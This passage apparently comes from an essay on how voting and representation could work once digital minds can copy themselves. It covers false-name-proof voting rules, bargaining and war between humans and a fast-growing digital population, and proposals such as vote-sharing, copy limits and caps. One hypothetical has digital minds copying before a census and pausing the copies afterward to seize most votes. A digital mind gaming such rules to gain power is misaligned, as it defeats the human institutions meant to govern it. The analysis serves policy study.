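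With two options, let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the chance that option A wins with *x* votes for A and *y* for B. By neutrality, *P*(1, 1) is one half. A second vote for A cannot raise A's chance, because A's first supporter would then cast it under a false name. It cannot lower A's chance either, because a genuine second supporter would then stay at home. So *P*(2, 1) is also one half. Repeating this step for both options shows that *P*(*x*, *y*) is one half whenever each option has at least one vote.

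**When extra votes cost something.** The result changes a great deal if adding a vote has a price. Wagman and Conitzer give each voter one free vote and charge *c* for every further one, measured against a value of 1 for getting the preferred option. When both options have votes and A is ahead, their best rule chooses A with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x-y)\right)$$

Each extra vote costs *c* and raises A's chance of winning by at most *c*, so nobody gains by buying one. If *c* is 0.001, a lead of 500 votes makes A certain to win. In a large electorate, leads are nearly always bigger than that, so the rule almost always chooses the option the majority prefers. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extended the approach to other kinds of cost.

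But an extra vote benefits everyone on the same side, and they can share its cost. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters agree to cast one extra vote apiece, A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each of them gains 0.3 for a cost of 0.15. A rule that also withstands such deals has to respond much more weakly to large leads. With *c* at 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of voters preferring A, such a rule picks the minority's option at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates. Newark's developers coordinated in a similar way through their many companies. Digital minds copied from the same original might find it even easier to cooperate.

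Unlike a false identity, a copy of a digital mind might be harmed if it is ignored. Counting each person once would no longer settle what the majority wanted, because the number of persons would depend partly on who had decided to make copies. Douceur's remedy, a trusted registry, would fail too, because it could confirm that a thousand instances were separate beings and the original would still have gained 999 allies.

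Conitzer's proof still applies if the copies reliably vote as their original would, since the rule receives the same votes as if the original had cast them all. The problem shrinks if copies soon disagree with one another, because an original that could not predict their votes would gain little by making them. A vote-sharing rule avoids the theorem by dropping its first condition. It gives all instances that come from the same original one vote between them, so copying adds nothing to their total. This requires someone to keep an honest record of every copy's descent.

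### Bargaining with a side that expects to grow

Groups that dislike a voting rule can threaten to fight over it. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that would leave both better off, as Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed under broad conditions. One reason he gives for why wars happen anyway is that nobody may be able to enforce the settlement. He compares countries to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise not to.

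Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power create commitment problems. The side that is gaining power can promise to be generous later, but it will want to break the promise once it is strong. The other side foresees this and fights while it can still win.

In an invented example, humans and digital minds divide one unit of resources a year for two years. The humans would win a war with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.1 next year. A war destroys a fifth of the resources in every year from then on, and the winner keeps the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth an expected 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 units to the humans and 0.16 to the digital minds. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the humans all of this year's resources and half of next year's, since the humans would get 1.5 units and the digital minds 0.5.

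Next year, however, the digital minds need to offer the humans only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The most that humans can count on from peace is therefore 1.08, and they do better by attacking. In general, if *p* is the humans' chance of winning now, *p′* their chance next year and *d* the fraction that war destroys, they attack when

$$2p(1-d) > 1 + p'(1-d)$$

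If their chance fell only to 0.7, peace would be worth 1.56 and they would keep it. They would also keep it if their chance fell to 0.1 but war destroyed half the resources.

Better information would not prevent this war, because both sides already know how it would go and what will happen next year. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted. Earlier theories had mostly attributed war to uncertainty. In Fearon's other explanation, for example, governments conceal their strength to get better terms.

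The power that shifts can be voting power. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as territory with military value. An indexed rule can have the same effect, because conceding it today gives a fast-growing group more influence over every later decision, including decisions about the rule. A freeze stops the shift in votes but not a shift in wealth or military strength, and a group that has grown strong may refuse to keep honouring the freeze.

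### One million digital minds and eight billion humans

In a hypothetical society of 8 billion humans and 1 million digital minds, the digital minds double in number every month until they reach 80 billion, the most that the available hardware can run. The human population stays the same, and every human and every instance, young or old, counts towards its group's votes. The digital minds would number 4.1 billion at month 12 and 8.2 billion at month 13, when they would outnumber the humans. They would reach the hardware limit during month 17.

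The table shows the digital minds' percentage of all votes under six rules. The cap lets their share move towards exact proportion by at most one percentage point a year.

| Rule | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed every year | 0.0125 | 33.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Indexed every ten years | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Frozen at the starting shares | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
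| Fixed half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Vote-sharing between copies | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Indexed yearly, with the cap | 0.0125 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

**Yearly indexing.** After the first count, the humans would have 66.1 per cent of the votes, just under the two-thirds that many constitutions require for an amendment. They would have one year to change the rule by themselves. A year later, the digital minds could amend the constitution without any human votes. Powell's mechanism would be strongest during that first year, because everyone could foresee the shift in voting power.

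The digital minds overtake the humans quickly because their number doubles every month. If doubling took a year, this would happen in year 13. The starting number matters much less, since beginning with 1,000 digital minds instead of a million would delay the crossing by only ten months. The digital minds' final share of 90.9 per cent depends entirely on the hardware limit. A limit of 8 billion would give the two groups half each, and a limit of 800 billion would give the digital minds 99 per cent.

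We can also calculate how far a single count could move the shares. If one group multiplies by a factor *m* between counts while the other stays the same size, its share can rise by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}-1}{\sqrt{m}+1}$$

A group that doubled every 35 years, as India's population did between 1971 and 2011, could increase its share by at most about 5 percentage points in ten years against a group of constant size. If a group doubled every month, officials would have to count about every nine days to keep to the same limit. With yearly counts, its share could in theory rise by up to 97 points between counts. The largest gain in the table is smaller, at 57 points between the first and second counts, because the digital minds had run out of hardware.

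Indexing every ten years gives the same result as a freeze for the first ten years. Then the digital minds' share of the vote goes from almost nothing to 90.9 per cent in one step. A shift that large, on a date everyone knows in advance, comes close to the worst case in Powell's theory.

The result also depends on when the rule counts the population. Because only the number on census day matters, the digital minds could stay at one million for eight and a half years, start copying 17 months before the census, and pause nearly all the copies the day after. They would then hold 90.9 per cent of the votes for the next decade, unless officials excluded paused copies or counted again.

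**Half and half.** At the start, one digital vote would be worth 8,000 human votes. The two would be about equal at month 13, and from month 17 a digital vote would be worth a tenth of a human one. Each group's share of the vote is fixed, so these figures depend only on the two population sizes, and neither group could gain votes from the other by growing.

But the race to copy would continue inside each half if its members still had one vote each. Suppose one of the million digital minds made a million copies of itself and nobody else copied. It and its copies would make up half of the digital population and hold a quarter of all votes. If representation were indexed to a single count of everyone, they would hold about 0.0125 per cent of the votes. Giving a small group a large fixed share therefore makes copying far more rewarding for individuals within it.

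Under **vote-sharing**, the digital minds' share stays near 0.0125 per cent because the million starting minds count as separate originals. Once the hardware is full, each original and its copies number 80,000 on average, so an instance has one 80,000th of a vote. If all the starting minds were copies of one earlier mind, they would share one vote in a society of 8 billion voters.

The total depends on how an original is defined, not on the doubling time or the hardware limit. If a developer could train a slightly different mind from scratch and register it as new, developers would compete by training new minds instead of copying existing ones, and the digital minds' share would rise as fast as developers could produce new originals. The starting freeze gives almost the same figures without any record of descent, but it would also ignore growth in the human population, and copying within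 the digital share would be as rewarding as it is under the half-and-half split.

If the digital minds' share of the votes could rise by at most one percentage point a year, they would reach a third of the votes in year 34, half in year 50 and their full 90.9 per cent in year 91. Doubling the cap would bring the halfway point forward to year 25, but faster copying or more hardware would not bring it forward at all. Once their share of the population was far above their permitted share of the votes, further copying would bring no immediate gain.

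The cap keeps the yearly shift in votes small, which should give the humans less reason to strike early, but it depends on the digital minds accepting it for decades. By year 2 they would outnumber the humans ten to one and have 2 per cent of the votes, a representation ratio of about 0.02. Powell expects a newly strong group to break the kind of promise they would be making, to wait another 48 years for half the votes, unless courts, armed forces or control of the hardware could enforce it.

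## Proposals for representing digital minds

Every row of the last table depends on officials being able to tell one digital mind from another. Philosophers disagree about how to do this even for current AI systems, and the choice of what counts as one mind can change the total a millionfold.

### What one digital mind would be

A chatbot user sees one name, one conversation and one "I". *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that behind these there may be a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), many short-lived computations, retrieved memories, safety filters and outside search tools. The "I" could refer to the model, the service, the character or the session, so if a chatbot asked for a vote, officials would not know which of these to register.

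*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares the main candidates for what counts as a digital mind. One is the model, identified by its design and weights. Another is a physical instance, such as a chip running the model. A third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever chips do the computing. The paper adds two candidates based on personas, the characters a model can adopt. An instance-persona is a character in one conversation, and a model-persona is a character across all the conversations in which it appears.

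Suppose a company runs one model on 10,000 chips, each handling 100 conversations at once, and presents it as three characters: a tutor, a companion and a sales assistant.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds | How someone could add more |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Train another model |
| Model-persona | 3 | Write another character |
| Physical instance | 10,000 | Buy more chips |
| Virtual instance | 1,000,000 | Open more conversations |
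| Instance-persona | 1,000,000 or more | Open more conversations, or switch characters within one |

According to *Where is the Mind?*, philosophers tend to favour the virtual instance, or something close to it, as the thing that could have mental states. But they are not designing an electorate. If each conversation were a voter, anyone with an account could add voters by opening chat windows. A count of models would be much harder to inflate, but if each conversation did have interests of its own, a million beings would share one vote.

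*This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that users may feel able to recognise Claude, an AI system from the company Anthropic, by its behaviour without knowing whether they are dealing with a model, a running program or a conversation. Officials could not compile an electoral roll by recognising behaviour, because a thousand simultaneous conversations would all seem like Claude. They would also have to settle questions that the paper lists from the philosophical literature, such as whether an interlocutor survives an interruption, a move to other hardware or a change in its parameters. If a developer retrained a model, for example, officials would have to decide whether the voter on the roll still existed.

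An emulation of a particular human would be easier to count, since each running copy would have its own memories from the moment of copying. Even so, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively claims that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, harming a thousand identical copies would be about a thousand times as bad as harming one.

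Whether a thousand copies of a digital mind should have a thousand votes depends partly on what votes are for. If a vote protects the voter's interests, each copy needs one. But if an election pools people's judgments, as a jury does, identical copies add nothing after the first, because they will all judge the evidence the same way.

### Pausing, merging and running faster

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers store enough information to revive their most advanced systems later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of a system's running cost on storage. A service that stored the final state of a million conversations a day would have 365 million stored states after a year. If stored states counted towards representation, they would soon outweigh the minds that were running. If they did not, an owner could remove opponents from the count by pausing them. Lebanese politicians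 had a similar argument about whether to count emigrants, who might or might not return.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked users of the forum LessWrong how democracy might work among copied human minds. One commenter on his post, *Ideas wanted*, worried that minds would multiply just before an election and merge again afterwards. If each running copy has one vote, a mind gains votes by splitting and loses them by merging. If copies share one vote, two copies have half a vote each, and the merged mind has one vote again.

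Someone else on the forum asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten times the votes, because it would experience a four-year term of office as 40 years. Shulman and Bostrom think that, with enough hardware, digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. But if speed made no difference to votes, an owner could get the most votes from a given amount of computing power by running copies slowly. With enough memory to hold them, a thousand copies could run at a thousandth of normal speed on roughly the computing power that one mind needs at normal speed. Each copy would have a full vote and about nine hours of experience a year.

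Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to make developers replace obsolete minds very often. If a computer hosted a new mind every hour, it would host 8,760 in a year, but a single census would count only one.

Officials could avoid most of these puzzles by counting hours of experience over a year instead of heads on one day. A paused mind would add nothing, a fast one would add more than a slow one, and a mind that existed for an hour would add an hour. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would at first take about twice the hardware. The total would therefore closely follow computing power, and whoever had the most of it would get the most votes. A forum user similarly objected that weighting votes by speed would give the rich more power.

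### How soon and how many

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, reports expert forecasts on the subject. The respondents who agreed to be named include the philosophers David Chalmers and Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. Many of the others also write about AI minds or the dangers of AI. People who think the subject is pointless are less likely to answer a long survey about it, so the forecasts may give earlier dates and larger numbers than a broader group would. Chalmers and another respondent, Patrick Butlin, also commented on the survey while it was being developed.

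Any forecast of the number of digital minds combines a guess about when somebody will build a system that qualifies as a mind with a guess about how many copies would follow. Experts could disagree about the date even if they agreed on every technical fact, because they disagree about what a mind is. Economics can help estimate the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people could keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earned enough to pay for it.

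In a hypothetical example, a computer that runs one mind costs $10,000, and the mind earns $20,000 a year after electricity and upkeep. That buys a second computer in six months, so the population doubles twice a year. As more minds compete for the same work, their wages fall, and growth stops when a new mind can earn no more than the cost of making and running it. The number of digital voters would then depend on the labour market. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such wages might be too low for humans to live on. Humans would need income from property or the state, and the digital majority could vote on both.

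Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines in detail an economy of emulated human brains, which he calls ems. This economy might double every month or so, and most ems would be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. If he is right, an election with one vote per copy would mainly reflect the opinions of those few people, weighted by how often employers had copied them.

### Calo's choice between copying and voting

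Law professors writing about thinking machines had mostly picked one manageable question. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) calls this cheating and offers a harder case, the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He borrows a machine imagined by another legal scholar, James Boyle, that announces it is self-aware, a claim nobody can refute. Boyle had asked whether people could still shut it down.

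In Calo's version, the machine has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". It claims the right to copy itself, which is the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies then believe they should be counted when seats in Congress are divided among the states, and eventually they ask to vote. Calo argues that granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, so he asks which right we should take away.

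Digital minds would cause problems for House apportionment in the United States even before they could vote. If the census counted instances as residents, a data centre with about 761,000 of them would give its state roughly one more House member, chosen by the state's human voters.

In his 2018 *Keynote Address*, Calo wondered whether an AI that wanted to be president, a job with a minimum age of 35, should have to wait 35 years. Age limits assume that people start out helpless and grow up at about the same speed. A copy of an adult mind would be mature within minutes, so a minimum voting age would make it wait even though it had already matured.

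The paradox depends on reading both rights very broadly. *Skinner* struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising some repeat offenders, and a right not to be sterilised is much narrower than a right to have any number of children who can vote at birth. Human parents can have both rights because their children are few, arrive slowly, wait 18 years to vote and often disagree with them. A legislature could weaken either right without abolishing it, by limiting copies, delaying their votes or reducing the weight of each vote. Calo considers the problem remote and returns to the robots of his own day without choosing between the two rights.

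### If human beings could clone themselves

Citing Calo, Shulman and Bostrom argue that democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital majority to political control, including control of welfare payments and property law. They doubt that humans would accept this from other humans. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor, they write, societies would soon limit births, perhaps with a quota of permits or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. Otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system.

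If adults could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. A person might have to share one vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if such rules would be acceptable for humans who could copy themselves, they may be acceptable for digital minds that can.

This is a good test for prejudice, because a rule that people would refuse to live under themselves fails it. But passing the test is weaker evidence that a rule is fair. The argument relies partly on a prediction of what human voters would do, and voters have often adopted unfair rules. Most people also have no clones and no prospect of any, so they lose nothing by agreeing that clones should have less than a full vote.

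Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. This principle seems to count against vote sharing, because an emulation with a thousandth of a vote might differ from a human with a whole vote mainly in its origin. They reply that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. For example, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage the practice. That reply is consistent, but it means the principle protects a copy from abuse without settling how much political weight the copy should have.

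### A fixed share for humans

A fixed share of the votes would privilege humans, and Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend this. Humans would hold most of the power at the start, so a theory that bases justice on bargaining might grant them a large share, though Shulman and Bostrom remark elsewhere that weighting claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". A species might also be entitled to favour its own members, as states spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Or people might owe more to members of their community, but that community would include digital minds who worked as administrators, advisers or assistants, and we may have closer ties to them than to distant human strangers.

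Against all of these arguments, Shulman and Bostrom note that people once widely accepted similar ones for favouring their own group and used them to justify oppression. They ask whether preferring humans to digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy, and answer that it depends on the kind of mind. Some digital minds might differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, and treating them differently need not be prejudice. That reasoning does not justify treating a faithful emulation of a human brain differently from a human.

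Emulations also make it hard to decide who belongs in the human share. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. If people who moved into software kept their place in the human share, they could copy themselves and outvote everyone who still had a body. If they lost that place, a dying woman who chose emulation would give up her political rights to stay alive. Lebanon's parliament, by contrast, can rely on old registers to show which community a person belongs to.

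The size of the share matters as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, because in a vastly richer world 0.01 per cent could still make every human wealthy. But however large the economy grows, a group with 0.01 per cent of the votes can be outvoted on everything, including whether it keeps its 0.01 per cent of the resources.

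To protect themselves, humans would need enough votes to block a constitutional change, which in many countries is just over a third. With 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds, a third of the votes would give humans a representation ratio of 3.7, about half of Malta's in the European Parliament. With 800 billion digital minds, the ratio would be about 34, close to that of Lakshadweep in India. A blocking third is much less open to the charge of unjust privilege than a permanent human majority, because it would not let humans govern everyone else. But it would still let a small minority keep an unfair constitution.

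Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might preserve the human share by designing most new minds to support it. They compare the result to societies that protect costly minorities such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They recognise that this sounds like manufacturing consent, and that many people would object to parents who engineered a child's opinions before birth. They reply that a programmer has no neutral default and must give a new mind some preferences. That justifies choosing the preferences with care, but the resulting support would not be evidence that the arrangement is fair, since the same technique would have produced support for almost any other arrangement.

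### One vote for every instance

The moral case for indexing representation to population is that each instance might be able to suffer and did not choose how it came into the world. If a rich family has ten children, each can vote as an adult, even though money helped to raise them.

Money would matter far more for copies, however. Suppose running an instance costs a dollar an hour. If it only has to exist for an hour on census day, a million extra members cost a million dollars. A one-year condition like the City of London's would raise the cost of each idle member to $8,760. But instances whose work covered their running costs would cost their owner nothing on net, so the largest employers of digital minds would get their voters free.

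The labour market would also influence what kind of mind became numerous. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, because employers want compliant workers, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Under an indexed rule, this underclass could hold most of the votes yet be the group least inclined to use them on its own behalf. More generally, they fear that unregulated copying would let whatever reproduces fastest in the short run override the values of existing electorates.

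### One vote between an original and its copies

A reply on Armstrong's forum page also proposed vote sharing. Its writer assumed that copies would start with their original's opinions, so the political balance would shift only when someone changed their mind.

Sharing one vote among copies works less well when the voter did not choose to be copied. If an employer made 9,999 copies of a worker, each of the 10,000 would have a ten-thousandth of a vote, though none of the copies asked for this and the original may not have either. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the crimes that could happen inside a computer. Vote sharing would give criminals a political reason to commit it. Someone who stole the file of a popular dissident and ran a million copies in a locked data centre could cut her vote to almost nothing.

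A legislature could close this loophole by dividing the vote only when the original had agreed to the copying. It would then have to decide how much voting power to give the stolen copies. If each had a full vote, the dissident's friends would have a reason to arrange the theft, but if they had none, a million victims would have no say.

The argument for making copies share a vote also weakens with time. Two copies are nearly the same voter a minute after they separate, but after 30 years of separate lives they may have little in common except their childhood. Someone on the forum suggested giving copies their own votes once they had diverged. Others answered that designers could make minds that did not diverge, and that any required percentage of difference would be easy to fake. One person added that if the government dictated how copies had to differ so that they would vote differently,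 it might as well set the policy itself.

A fixed waiting period before voting is easier to run, and human children already have one. It would delay growth in votes without limiting it. With an 18-year wait, a population that doubled every month could still become a majority of the electorate in year 19.

### Weighting voters by how different they are

Another idea from the discussion was to build a leader from memories that every voter contributed, and to merge the duplicates. A person's copies would contribute nearly the same memories, so making more copies would add almost no influence. Voting could use the same principle. Officials would measure how similar each pair of voters is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Each voter's weight would be 1 divided by the sum of their similarities to all voters, including 1 for themselves.

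If *n* copies all have similarity *s* to one another and none to anyone else, their combined weight is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}$$

which can never exceed 1/*s*, however many copies there are.

| Similarity between copies | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

This formula improves on vote sharing because the copies' combined weight rises as they diverge, and it requires no record of which minds were copied from which. It would also apply to separately trained minds that turned out almost the same, which a developer could otherwise register as new originals.

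The results depend on how officials measure similarity. If they compared opinions, the votes of people who agreed with one another would count for less. In the extreme case, 999 voters who wanted one thing would tie with a single voter who wanted another, much as in Conitzer's coin-tossing rule. If they compared memories or personality, an owner could give each copy a different invented past. Officials would also need to inspect the minds of all voters, including humans, and few people would accept that as a condition of voting.

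### Limits on copying

A government could leave the voting rule alone and limit copying. This is kinder to new members than a frozen share or vote sharing, because every mind the law allows to exist has a full vote. Suppose a state starts with 8 billion humans and no digital minds, and each year permits new digital minds equal to 1 per cent of the whole population. If the number of humans stayed the same, digital minds would make up half the electorate after about 70 years.

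Whoever set the quota would in effect choose the future electorate. Governments already influence theirs through immigration law, but more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom's alternative, a bond for each new mind, would cover the cost of that mind's needs, but it would not stop a rich owner from changing the electorate by posting a million bonds.

Opponents say that limits on copying violate reproductive freedom, and Shulman and Bostrom concede that they would if a state imposed them on humans as we are now. One person on the forum called a world where he could not copy himself a hell. Still, the claim to copy freely seems weaker than the human claim to have children. Forced sterilisation is wrong in large part because it violates somebody's body, and refusing permission to duplicate a file does not. Deleting an existing copy would be far harder to defend than refusing permission to make one.

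Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty, because anyone with a suitable computer could make a copy in secret. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would therefore need to govern what happens on all hardware able to run such minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. The proposal protects privacy only if people trust the inspector's software.

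If illegal copies appeared anyway, the state would have to decide what to do with them. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* foresaw either a huge majority of copies without rights or a huge underground that the government brutally repressed. Another proposed deterring illegal copying by transferring the maker's property, titles and rights to the copy. A third pointed out that a mind about to copy itself has no reason to care more about the one that will be called the original than about the copy, so the threat might not deter anybody.

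### A limit on yearly change

A cap on how fast voting shares can move is a compromise between frozen and indexed shares. Humans might object that it only postpones their loss of control. Digital minds would have a stronger objection to the delay. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience the 50-year wait for half the votes in the earlier example as 50,000 years, and a mind that existed for a month would never benefit.

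The difference in speed between humans and digital minds is also a reason for slow change. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. Humans who could not keep up would need institutions that change slowly enough for them to follow. A cap set in calendar years provides this, but it disadvantages the faster digital minds.

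Both sides would have to trust the schedule, and the most obvious danger is that the stronger side would stop honouring it, as Powell's theory predicts. Bostrom and Shulman offer a possible remedy that no human state has had. Two distrustful parties could jointly build AI systems, called treaty bots, to enforce an agreement, using a design that both can inspect. The method fails if one party can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. To prevent that, the less capable party could design the system and the more capable one check it, but the less capable party might not be able to build one good enough. Humans would probably have this problem in a treaty with faster, cleverer digital minds. Exact copies of a loyal enforcer could also preserve a tyranny as easily as a fair schedule.

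### Owners who control their copies' votes

Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. This choice resembles Calo's, but they emphasize the copies' reliability as well as their number. A million copies would be new voters if they made up their own minds, but if they always agreed with their maker, they would be more like the companies of Newark's developers.

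An owner could influence how digital minds vote without giving them orders. He could start a hundred versions of a mind, interview them all, and copy the one whose politics suited him. He could also test arguments on one copy until he found those that worked, then use them on the rest. Bostrom and Shulman describe how experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that an attacker could exploit across the whole group. Human campaigners also test messages, but not on exact duplicates of the voters.

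The secret ballot would protect digital voters less than it protects humans. It works because an employer who threatens or bribes a voter cannot check how they voted. An owner with a recently saved copy of a digital voter could run the copy, show it the same ballot and watch how it votes. Even without doing this, the owner would control what the voter read, how fast it ran and whether it kept running after the election.

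Under vote sharing, an owner with a thousand copies of one mind would control at most one vote, but he could still control a thousand votes by owning a thousand separately trained minds. A fixed share of votes for digital minds would protect the human share, but owners would still compete to control the digital share. Copying permits would only shift that competition to whoever received them.

A legislature could refuse votes to any mind that has an owner. If it still counted owned minds when dividing seats, it would recreate the incentive of the three-fifths clause. If it didn't count them, they would have no representation, and politicians who feared their votes would have a reason to keep them owned. Even freeing a mind would not guarantee its independence if its owner had already shaped its opinions.

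Bostrom and Shulman propose having an earlier saved state of a mind review later changes to it and approve or veto them, which could detect some tampering. Election officials might ask such a saved state whether an owner had altered the voter since it joined the roll. The method cannot help if the maker designed the mind to be loyal from the start, because there is no earlier, freer version to consult.

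### No votes for AI systems

The simplest way to avoid all these difficulties is to give AI systems no votes. Utah's legislature and the sponsors of Delaware's amendment have moved in this direction. The strongest reason would be that no AI system has interests of its own. *We Built a Mirror* is sceptical in this way, and its subtitle refers to "the Fallacy of AI Consciousness". If it is right about present and future systems, there is nobody to represent, and giving a chatbot a vote would give its owner an extra one. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, think that a good enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that it is not obvious whether current systems are conscious to some degree.

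Someone could accept that digital minds have interests and still deny them votes. Children and foreign residents have interests too, and most cannot vote in national elections. An instance that exists for an hour will also not live under the government it helps choose. The comparison with children and foreign residents is weak for a digital mind that lasts, because children grow up, and foreign residents can usually vote somewhere else or apply for citizenship. A permanent ban would leave even a mature and independent emulation with no prospect of voting.

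Human advocates could speak for digital minds without casting votes for them. Bostrom and Shulman want at least the largest AI organisations to appoint someone whose duties include representing digital minds' interests. They compare existing AI systems to infants and most animals, which also depend on human advocates. An advocate avoids the counting problem, since one person can speak for a thousand instances or a billion. But the minds could not dismiss a bad advocate, just as Manchester could not dismiss the other towns' MPs who were said to represent it. A company's own advocate would also have to criticise her employer. Bostrom and Shulman would make the role more independent over time and eventually add government regulation, although in 2023 they thought it too early to call for regulation.
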